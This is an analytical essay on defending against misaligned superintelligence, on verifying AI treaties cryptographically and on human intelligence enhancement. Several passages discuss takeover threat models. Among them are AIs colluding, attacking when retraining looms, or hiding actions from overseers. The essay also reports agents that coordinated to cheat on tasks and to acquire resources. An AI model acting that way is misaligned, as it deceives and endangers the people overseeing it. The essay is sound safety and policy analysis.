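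Davidson's test should work better for defences that experts already know about. They know that hospitals need cleaner air and that old C programs need replacing, so they would notice if an AI never proposed either, but not if it left out an idea that no human biologist could have had. Even an obvious omission may look innocent if governments have neglected the same defence for years. This is a strong reason to install known defences while AI models are still too weak to sabotage them.

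Formal verification would make some sabotage harder, but Thane Ruthenis warned that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the program that checks the proofs, or people's misunderstandings of what a tool does.

### How much would a short lead matter?

Suppose one company has a trustworthy AI, but it is six months behind a misaligned one. Kokotajlo fears that the trustworthy AI would lose, because the misaligned one could think of a strategy it had missed or undermine its countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than that. Davidson thinks a six-month delay could be fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

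Davidson is right only if the attacker needs years. Suppose a defender needs three years to protect the country's buildings and starts six months after the attacker. If the attacker also needs three years to build its weapons and robots, the defender will have finished about five-sixths of the work when the attack comes, but if the attacker needs only four months, the attack will come before the defender has started.

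A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. If AI capability doubles every *D* months, an AI that is *L* months ahead is

2^(*L*/*D*)

times as capable. A six-month lead makes it twice as capable when the doubling time is six months, but 64 times as capable when the doubling time is one month. Buterin recognised this problem in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He said that ordinary exponential growth preserves the ratio between competitors, whereas faster growth widens it. In the worst case, the first company to find some huge improvement would quickly find all the others and take over everything.

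In late 2026, the leading AI companies are close in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and is three points behind on another. CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that when Anthropic needs a lead to give it time for safety work, it will probably have less than a month. The small gap between companies helps Buterin's case, but it doesn't show that any of them could make a superintelligence trustworthy.

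### Would rival AIs protect people or join forces?

Buterin wants capable AI in many hands, partly so that no single AI becomes too powerful for the rest to resist. Suppose each company's AI had an independent 20% chance of being trustworthy. With five companies, the chance that at least one was trustworthy would be

1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 ≈ 67%

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, doubts that the AIs would be so independent. He points out that even thousands of companies would be training AI with similar methods and data. If the AIs were either all trustworthy or all untrustworthy, having five would leave the chance of a trustworthy one at 20%. Competition might also tempt companies to skip safety work. If that reduced each AI's chance of being trustworthy to 5%, there would be only a 23% chance that at least one of five independent AIs was trustworthy.

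Scott Alexander, a writer who also worked on *AI 2027*, has defended an alternative in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, and use their lead to make one AI safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is much the same as any other plan to win a race because "we are the good guys". He fears that such companies would come to see each other as threats, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). He has also suggested splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation would hold them all.

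*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would most like everyone, including governments, to agree to a pause. Kokotajlo also opposes building one dominant AI and favours international regulation. So the disagreement is mainly about what to do if governments fail to act.

Having several AIs would not help if they cooperated against people. Finnveden worries that several misaligned superintelligences would overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. There is already some evidence of unwanted cooperation between AI agents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. But these agents came from a single company, and AIs from rival companies might find it harder to trust one another.

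One of the AIs might even side with people. Davidson suggests offering a misaligned AI a reward for informing on the others. He thinks people could make more credible promises than a lawbreaking AI could, because people have legal institutions they want to preserve. Ruthenis replies that people could not enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once it no longer needed them. Finnveden favours offering deals but thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if this would prevent a takeover. He also doubts that people could judge which AI was telling the truth.

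Deals therefore look most promising early on, while AIs still need people and people can check the AIs' accusations. Davidson gives the example of evidence that an AI had tried to copy its own weights out of the company. A human investigator could understand such evidence, but might not understand an accusation about a flaw in an advanced weapon design.

### Attacks that nobody has planned for

Demski also thinks Buterin has answered the wrong question, because a superintelligence would probably choose a better way to kill people than any they could think of. Blocking disease, hacking and persuasion might only rule out the methods people already know. Discussing recent discoveries in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly warns in *AI #197* that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered. Buterin admits his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms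 made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise), but he thinks neither could produce a sudden, complete victory.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that endorses d/acc, recommends several layers of defence. It compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but together let very little through. If three layers each independently let through 10% of attacks, together they let through only 0.1%. That calculation makes sense for accidents and for criminals who don't know where the holes are, but it is far too optimistic for a superintelligence, which could search for a single attack that gets through every layer.

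Even so, some defences, such as air filters, work against attacks that nobody has predicted. Closing off the easiest routes also leaves an attacker with methods that may be slower, need more equipment or attract more attention. This would matter most against an AI that is still confined to data centres and has to act through computers or through people it can pay or deceive. An AI that already controlled factories and armed robots would have many other ways to attack.

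Buterin describes his approach, d/acc, as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where it is practical, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the best strategy for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs are aligned. Kokotajlo's argument is a good reason not to treat d/acc as a replacement for alignment research, and Buterin does not treat it as one.

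### Will anyone build the defences in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is sceptical that people will build defences before they need them. Before reading Buterin's essay, he asked where he could find an AI that would talk people out of psychosis brought on by AI, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even after COVID-19, governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested massively in defences.

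Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a partial counterexample, but it gave defenders only about two months' head start, and many organisations could not have acted that quickly. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it, which nobody has updated, depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker with AI can try thousands of targets without asking permission, while defenders wait for budgets and approval, so defenders would still be slower even with equally good AI.

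Timing is a particular problem for defence against persuasion. Kokotajlo says that in the *AI 2027* scenario, nobody could build a good enough AI adviser until 2028, when the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who would build such advisers and how they would get them into use. Both agree that defence is more realistic if AI timelines are longer. A pause would help if it came before the leading AI could interfere.

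### Could defence delay or deter a takeover?

Defences may prevent sudden extinction without preventing an AI takeover. Kokotajlo admits that a real conflict might look more like "a messy war" than the quick massacre in his scenario. But even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to beat an army of robots built in the United States and China. An AI might also gain lasting control by winning the trust of governments without releasing a pathogen, and air filters would not stop that.

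A delay could still help if people used it well. If an attack became obvious before it was complete, governments might have time to shut down data centres, or a second AI might find a countermeasure. The delay would help much less if the attacker had already copied itself to machines that nobody could switch off.

Buterin also hopes that defences would deter an AI from attacking at all. An AI that already had a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that would probably fail in part. Suppose it values complete victory at 1, defeat at 0 and not attacking at *w*, and that an attack would succeed with probability *p*. It should attack only if

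*p* > *w*

If defences lower *p* from 95% to 60%, they deter an AI with a *w* of 0.8 but not one with a *w* of 0.3. An AI that expects people to retrain or replace it has little to lose, so it might attack even with poor odds. A credible offer of resources would raise *w*, so deals and defences could work well together.

Deterrence may also be temporary. An AI that expects to be much stronger next year has good reason to wait, so its *w* is high today, but it may attack once its chances improve. To stay safe, people would have to use that time to strengthen their defences faster than the AI gained power, or to replace the AI with one they could trust.

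## Can cryptography let rivals check an agreement to limit AI?

A pause would give people time to install defences and work on alignment, but neither the United States nor China is likely to stop if the other might carry on in secret. As Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also holding back. Verification, or checking that a developer or state is keeping an agreement about AI, could provide that confidence.

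In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories think those tools are not yet available, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### The conflict between checking and secrecy

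An inspector who can read a company's training code can also copy it. Arms inspectors have faced this problem for decades. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he worried that what they learned about his security forces would help foreign powers attack him, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led survey by Harack, Trager and colleagues (July 2025). The biotechnology industry's trade secrets are one of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system.

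Cryptography may ease the conflict, because a program can examine secret information and report only whether it passes the check. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that both sides can read the whole program before it runs, whereas nobody can control what a human inspector notices and remembers.

### Checking a sample of a training record

A cryptographic commitment is the simplest of these tools. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same string. A developer adds some random characters to the file, so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing, and hands over the resulting string. When the developer later reveals the file, anyone can confirm that it is the same one. This takes almost no computing power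 and requires trust only in the hash function. But a developer can commit to a false record, so somebody still has to check the contents.

Take an invented treaty that forbids training AI on data about dangerous viruses. A developer divides a training run into 10,000 stages and saves the model's weights at the end of each one, along with the data and code for that stage. It sends the inspector a string for every file. Only then does the inspector pick 300 stages at random, and the developer brings the files for those stages to a secure computer that both sides have examined. For each stage, the computer does three things:

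1. It confirms that the files match the strings, so the developer cannot have tidied them up after learning which stages the inspector chose.
2. It searches the data for forbidden material.
3. It repeats the training from the stage's starting weights and confirms that the result matches the final weights in the record.

The inspector learns only whether each stage passed. If a share *q* of the stages is false, the chance that *n* random checks miss every false one is about

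(1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of the stages are false, 300 checks would miss them all about 5% of the time. The inspector needs no more checks for a longer run, and repeating 300 stages out of 10,000 takes 3% of the original computing. However, if only one of those 10,000 stages is false, the inspector has a 3% chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore good at catching cheating that affects much of a run, but would probably miss a single short burst of forbidden training.

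Repeating a computation exactly is also hard. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits turns 1,000 + 4 into 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many sums in parallel, not always in the same order, and even a tiny difference in the weights produces a completely different string. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May, describes a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that solves the problem for a finished model's answers. The participants largely left comparable evidence about training to future research.

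### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, you can convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend shows you the balls, hides them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colours differ, you can always answer correctly. If they were the same, you would have to guess, and would get 20 answers right in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes almost certain that the colours differ, but never learns which ball is which colour.

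For AI, the statement could be that a secret model reaches a certain score on a safety test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for proving this. The auditor decides what to measure, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor then chooses the test material, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit it. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. With short passages of text, proving the main calculations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second.

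The method is fast because it doesn't check how the developer trained the model, so it can't show that a training run stayed within a limit on computing. An earlier system produced proofs of the training, but it took about 15 minutes per training step for a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Research groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on proofs of how much computing a run used.

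A developer could also prove that one model is safe and then use another. An agreement could prevent this by requiring the developer to prove which model produced each answer. These proofs have usually required many orders of magnitude more computing than the answers themselves, though *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that the gap has narrowed in the past two years and that real-time proofs for the largest models are becoming plausible. With such proofs, an inspector has to trust only the mathematics and the software, not the developer's hardware.

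### Confidential computing

Confidential computing takes far less computation but requires more trust. A protected chip keeps its data encrypted, so that even the owner of the data centre cannot read it. The chip also contains a secret key, which it uses to sign a message identifying the program it is running. A remote inspector can check the signature to confirm that the approved program is handling the data. Nvidia already sells AI chips with these features.

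In a recent demonstration, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without any of them revealing its data to the others. This matters especially when testing for dangerous abilities, because a good test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain secrets, and a developer who saw the test could train the model to pass it. Harack thinks AI companies and government institutes could use this approach at scale today.

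The weak point is the chip's secret key. Anyone who extracts it can sign false messages, and the manufacturer may have kept a copy. Present chips give only limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access, which a data centre's owner has. Harack considers them probably good enough to protect commercial secrets but would not rely on them against the United States or China. Participants at the AViD workshop also heard that current versions are usually unsuitable for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

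To check work that involves state secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build, guard and monitor together. A country would do its ordinary work on its own computers, making cryptographic commitments to its files as it went, and later bring the files to the centre. The commitments would show whether the files were genuine, and approved programs would check them against the rules. How to build the centre securely is still a research problem.

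### Meters, cameras and inspectors

Physical measurements reveal less but are harder to fake with software. A power meter may be able to distinguish training a model from running a finished one without exposing the weights. The workshop's participants considered outside measurements more robust against some kinds of cheating than messages from chips that the other side controls. Both sides would still need safeguards such as seals and cameras to prevent tampering with the meter.

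Human inspectors can count the machines, trace the cables and check the seals. They would learn little from walking through a data centre beyond its layout and equipment. Such visits are less intrusive than those under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into military sites. But there are millions of AI chips, so inspectors could examine each one closely only once and would then have to rely on samples.

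### A weekly signature for AI chips

All these tools show what a computer has done, whereas Vitalik Buterin's proposal would let international bodies stop it. He would support a temporary 90–99% cut in computing power in an emergency, which would depend on a lock in every new industrial AI chip. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would publish digital signatures. A chip would keep running only if it received all three.

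The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one army's chips running while the rest stopped. Buterin suggests that chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter. This would make it difficult to pass the signatures secretly to a favoured customer. He would leave out consumer devices, which is one reason he aims for less than a 100% cut. He also thinks that having to go online every week would annoy people enough to prevent governments from extending the system to laptops. The switch would burden AI developers very little until somebody used it.

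The plan's main practical problem is that existing chips have no such lock. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing doubles every year and all new chips have the lock from now on. After *t* years, the locked share is

1 − 2^(−*t*)

This is 50% after one year, 75% after two and 94% after four. A 90% cut would not be possible for more than three years, even if every factory complied immediately. Confiscating or shutting down old machines would be quicker but much more intrusive.

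The switch could also be abused. Because chips need all three signatures, any one body could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a government that controlled that body could threaten to do so. A shutdown would harm hospitals and power companies that relied on AI, as well as AI developers. If each body had an independent 1% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 3% a year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce that to about 0.03%, but then a single cautious body could no longer stop a dangerous project. A capable AI might also steal the signing keys or persuade the officials who held them, so the switch would be most useful if the officials used it early.

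Harack and colleagues discuss less coercive licences, which a country could issue for its own chips while letting its rivals see when it did so. These licences would not give foreign governments an off switch, but that also means they could not be used to force anyone to stop.

### Why a hidden project is hard to rule out

A cryptographic proof can't rule out secret AI training runs, because it can only cover the files and machines that someone presents. Nuclear weapons present a similar difficulty, because no single demonstration could prove that a country has none, although exploding one would prove that it has them. However much evidence a developer supplies about a declared training run, it could still be conducting another at an undisclosed site.

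Inspectors can limit the possible size of a hidden AI project by counting chips. Advanced AI chips are easier to track than code because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography equipment needed for the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. If records show that a country has obtained a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 970,000, any hidden project has at most 30,000 of them, plus whatever the country has made in secret. Thirty thousand chips may or may not be enough to train a dangerous model, and the number needed falls as training methods improve.

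Inspectors can do something similar inside a declared chip. If the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and the approved program needs 50, the inspector can fill the other 30 with random data and later ask for it back. If the owner has replaced that data with a secret model, the chip can't return it. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker, a researcher at RAND, outlined a proposal to use such challenges to establish what a data centre is doing without replacing its hardware.

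Other evidence has to come from outside the declared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images (including infrared), documents from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspicious buildings. It also recommends checking the plans of new data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear plants. Searches for large hidden sites become less useful as developers get better at spreading one training run over many small sites, but whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still help. Inspecting computers in orbit would also be difficult.

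### Why rivals may not trust the same chip

American and Chinese officials may each suspect that the other country's chips contain a backdoor for its spies. Testing a finished chip can't rule this out. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying it. Taking one chip apart doesn't prove that the next is built the same way. The two sides could watch the chips being made, but that would expose some of the world's most valuable trade secrets.

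Attaching simpler devices to the network cables between AI chips may be easier than changing the chips themselves. These devices could produce cryptographic commitments to the data that passes through the cables. They would not need the fastest chips, so rivals could make them together in an older factory or choose a design simple enough to examine. Harack and colleagues think this equipment might take as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside AI chips, though they say the cost and difficulty of installing it everywhere are uncertain.

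Working together would let each side hide a flaw in the shared equipment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues that verification may be one of the more suitable subjects for joint research. There are Cold War precedents for such cooperation. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the electronic locks for its nuclear weapons, and in 1988 scientists from the two countries measured each other's nuclear tests to compare methods of checking a treaty.

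### How ready are the tools?

The Oxford survey judged several possible agreements by whether countries could verify them in 2025, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
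| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements already assume that developers can train large models across scattered sites and that training methods may improve quickly. They also assume that someone does the work. A pause depends mainly on being able to regulate data centres, so on this estimate the tools for one might be ready around 2030 if governments had started in 2025.

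By 2026, the engineering company Amodo was building a pilot system that repeats samples of the computation on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*. Another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack its verification equipment and publish the failures as well as the successes. Amodo has an interest in making the field sound promising, but an attacker's published failures would be better evidence than a successful demonstration. Participants in the AViD workshop thought many of the methods were not yet ready for use at scale.

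*Scaling Trust* (2026), a plan from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also describes advanced cryptography as still impractical for many uses, and secure hardware as practical but weaker. The programme is meant to help AI agents negotiate and make contracts safely, so treaties would benefit only indirectly.

If the critical period begins in 2027 or 2028, verification will therefore have to rely mostly on chip counts, power meters and people in data centres. That may be enough for a crude agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can see that a data centre has been disconnected from its power supply without a zero-knowledge proof. A deal that lets companies keep training AI within limits, like the AI Futures Project's plan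 to delay superintelligence until 2040, needs much more detailed checks.

### False confidence and concealment

An agreement that everyone keeps can still fail if it limits the wrong thing. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, a fixed limit on computing would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years. Safety tests have a similar weakness. As of 2026, AI's abilities were growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them, according to *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart work. A flawless proof that a model passed a poor test is little evidence that the model is safe, but it might still reassure a government.

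The record could also be false without the developer knowing. A misaligned AI that managed a data centre might run extra work and leave it out of the record. Repeating samples on separate computers would catch some of this, unless the same AI managed those computers too.

Privacy technology can hide forbidden work as well as legitimate secrets. A cloud company that cannot see what its customers are computing may not notice that one of them is training a dangerous model. ARIA also worries that AI agents skilled in cryptography could conspire against people. Governments could reduce the first danger by allowing encrypted work on large clusters only if a checking program that both sides have approved runs alongside it. Controlling how AI agents use cryptography would be much harder because the methods are public.

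Verification may also bring AI companies more money, since Harack expects it to make customers more willing to use AI for sensitive work. The effect is probably small compared with the existing demand for AI, and much of the work on verification would also make model weights harder to steal.

### Tools and political will

Better verification can make a deal acceptable to governments that already want one. War on the Rocks recounts that in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which needed intrusive checks. New ways of checking missiles later helped make the 1987 treaty possible. The change was also political, because the Soviet Union had resisted inspections on its territory for decades until Mikhail Gorbachev accepted them.

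AI poses a problem similar to the one in 1963. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Oxford survey found verification hardest for military uses of AI.

Even perfect checks might not produce a pause. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States may have to threaten China's trade to get a deal. Cryptography can show that both countries have stopped, but that won't make the country that is behind willing to stay there. Researchers from both countries are at least discussing verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China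 Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how the two governments might cooperate on it and the limits of that cooperation. Harack and colleagues expect most AI computing to remain impossible to verify unless governments decide to build and install the necessary equipment.

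## Would making people smarter reduce the risk?

Even with a long pause, the alignment problem may be too hard for anyone alive today. Some people therefore want to make humans more intelligent, an approach called human intelligence amplification (HIA). In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes strong enhancement as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius.

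Some supporters of enhancement hope that enhanced people could keep pace with AI and so stay in control of it, however capable it became. Others hope only that smarter people would solve alignment, or govern AI better, while governments held AI back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope of keeping pace, but they favour enhancement because it might make alignment solvable.

### Choosing among embryos

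Companies already sell embryo selection to parents who want a more intelligent child. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic fertilises several eggs. A laboratory then reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents can implant the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain is

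gain = *i*(*n*) × *σ* × *r*

Here *i*(*n*) is the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, *σ* is the genetic spread in IQ among one couple's embryos, and *r* is how closely the score tracks those genetic differences, from 0 to 1. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom used a spread of 7.5 points in 2014. With ten embryos, *i* is 1.54, so selection would add about 11.5 points if *r* were 1 and about 4.6 if *r* were 0.4.

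Researchers can estimate *r* by testing a score on siblings who have already been born. A recent test of a new commercial score used 4,642 pairs of British siblings and 736 American pairs. Within families, each extra standard deviation of score went with about 0.45 standard deviations of general cognitive ability, or 6.7 IQ points, after a correction for the unreliability of short tests. Siblings' scores vary only about 1/√2 as much as strangers' scores, so the score predicts a spread of about 4.75 points among siblings. Dividing this by 7.5 gives an *r* of about 0.63, and the expected gain from ten embryos becomes

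1.54 × 7.5 × 0.63 ≈ 7.3 IQ points

The researchers did not publish their full algorithm, so outsiders can't rebuild the score and check it. However, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, gets a similar answer. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he calculates that the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, using the most accurate predictor he thought possible. He doesn't consider this very effective, because a person who takes an IQ test twice within a month typically gets results about 8 points apart. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the gain is worth having than about its size.

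Adding more embryos soon brings diminishing returns:

| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain with *r* = 0.63 | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.9 points | 18.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.3 points | 24.3 points |

Ordinary IVF yields about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or implant successfully. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimates that selecting among ten embryos with the best polygenic score of the time could in theory add about 3 IQ points, but that these limits reduce the achievable gain to below 1 point in a model of real IVF patients.

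Embryo selection is still rare. According to NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026), the companies have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and dozens or possibly hundreds of babies have been born. Not all the companies predict IQ. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says polygenic scores aren't yet reliable enough for selecting embryos.

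Suppose 2% of babies, roughly the share born through IVF in the United States, each gained 7 IQ points from embryo selection. Those children would be about four times as likely as others to have an IQ above 145, but the number of such people in their generation would rise by only about 6%. Also, a child born in 2028 would not turn 20 until 2048. Selection in its present form is therefore too weak and too slow to produce many researchers who could solve a problem that today's best researchers cannot.

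### Repeated selection and editing

Iterated embryo selection could in theory produce much larger gains. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos, and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ten rounds of picking the best of ten would add about 130 IQ points. That would far exceed any human intelligence on record, and nobody knows whether a score based on ordinary people would still work at that level. The procedure also requires making healthy human eggs and sperm from other cells, which laboratories cannot yet do reliably.

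Benson-Tilsen thinks spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. A reader of his essay guessed about 50 years, because a lightly modified generation would first have to reach adulthood without serious problems. Even on Benson-Tilsen's estimate, the first enhanced adults would appear in the 2050s.

Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, and the child can pass the changes on. In 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes an informal moratorium on editing human embryos, even as the tools improved. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open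 the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage.

The companies in this field are small. Two startups that planned to make gene-edited babies, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics (Undark, 2026). Her new company is still trying to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another startup, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. Its early investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Particle News, *Altman and Armstrong back embryo editing startup Preventive*). US law prevents regulators from considering a trial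 that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose any use for at least ten years. They cite a lack of medical need, unresolved ethical questions and dangers such as mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry an edit. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist, told KQED that the kind of embryo editing Preventive has discussed is "unfortunately" feasible.

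That is a judgement about editing for disease, which may require changing only one gene. Raising intelligence would require hundreds of edits, because each variant adds so little. Scientists would also need to know which variants cause differences in intelligence. A polygenic score can work without this knowledge, since a variant that has no effect predicts intelligence just as well if people usually inherit it along with a useful one. But editing the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Editing for intelligence is therefore further away than the startups' work on disease suggests.

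### Could people keep pace with AI?

*Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares enhanced people to a cyborg horse. Somebody might eventually build one that could outrun a racing car, but nobody starting in 1908 could have built one in time to compete with the Model T. Genetically enhanced children would also need years to grow up, while AI companies release new models several times a year.

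Brain–computer interfaces avoid that wait because surgeons can implant them in adults. Vitalik Buterin hopes they will eventually let people merge with AI. In his 2023 essay on techno-optimism, he suggested that interfaces could cut the communication delay between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds. If people took part in every step of an AI's decisions, they would have less reason to leave high-level planning to the AI, and the AI would be less likely to do something they didn't want. Later, brain emulation could move more of the thinking into computers.

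The brain implants in published trials are very valuable to people who cannot speak or move, but they are still no faster than a healthy person's voice or hands. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with paralysis at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. The following year, Nicholas Card and colleagues reached 97.5% accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink's first patient controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second, while the company's engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. Most of the implant's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and Neuralink had to change its software to recover the lost performance.

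The brain may also be slower than the connection. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, whether they are typing or solving a Rubik's cube, although their senses take in around a billion. If so, a faster implant would not make a person decide much faster. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a screen already delivers words to the brain efficiently, and that an implant would do better only if it could write knowledge directly into a person's existing thoughts and skills. Scientists do not know how the brain stores those.

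Millisecond communication would therefore not be enough for Buterin's purpose. If an AI took a million actions a day and its human partner could judge one every second for eight hours, the person would judge 28,800 of them, or about 3%. They could choose the most important ones, but they would need the AI's help to identify them. A misaligned AI could hide the actions that mattered, and an implant able to write to the brain would give it another way to manipulate people.

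Drugs are available now but do much less. In a 2020 analysis of trials in healthy adults, Carl Roberts and colleagues found that modafinil, a drug for sleep disorders, improved performance on mental tests by about 0.12 standard deviations, and methylphenidate (Ritalin) by about 0.21. Amphetamine had no clear effect. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues later gave 40 people these drugs before a set of difficult packing puzzles. The drugs made people work harder but find worse solutions. Such drugs may help a tired researcher through an afternoon, but there is no sign that they could enable anyone to solve a problem that nobody could solve before.

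### Could smarter people solve alignment?

Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann to work on alignment while AI development is halted. They do not aim to make people smart enough to keep up with superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares think part of the problem is that people cannot tell whether they have solved alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares today's researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and are eventually proved wrong by an experiment, but the first failed experiment with a superintelligence could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a little more intelligent than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it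 did.

This is a guess about people who do not yet exist, and the evidence from the history of science is mixed. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, but even he could not reliably recognize when he was wrong, and he spent his last decades on a unified theory that failed.

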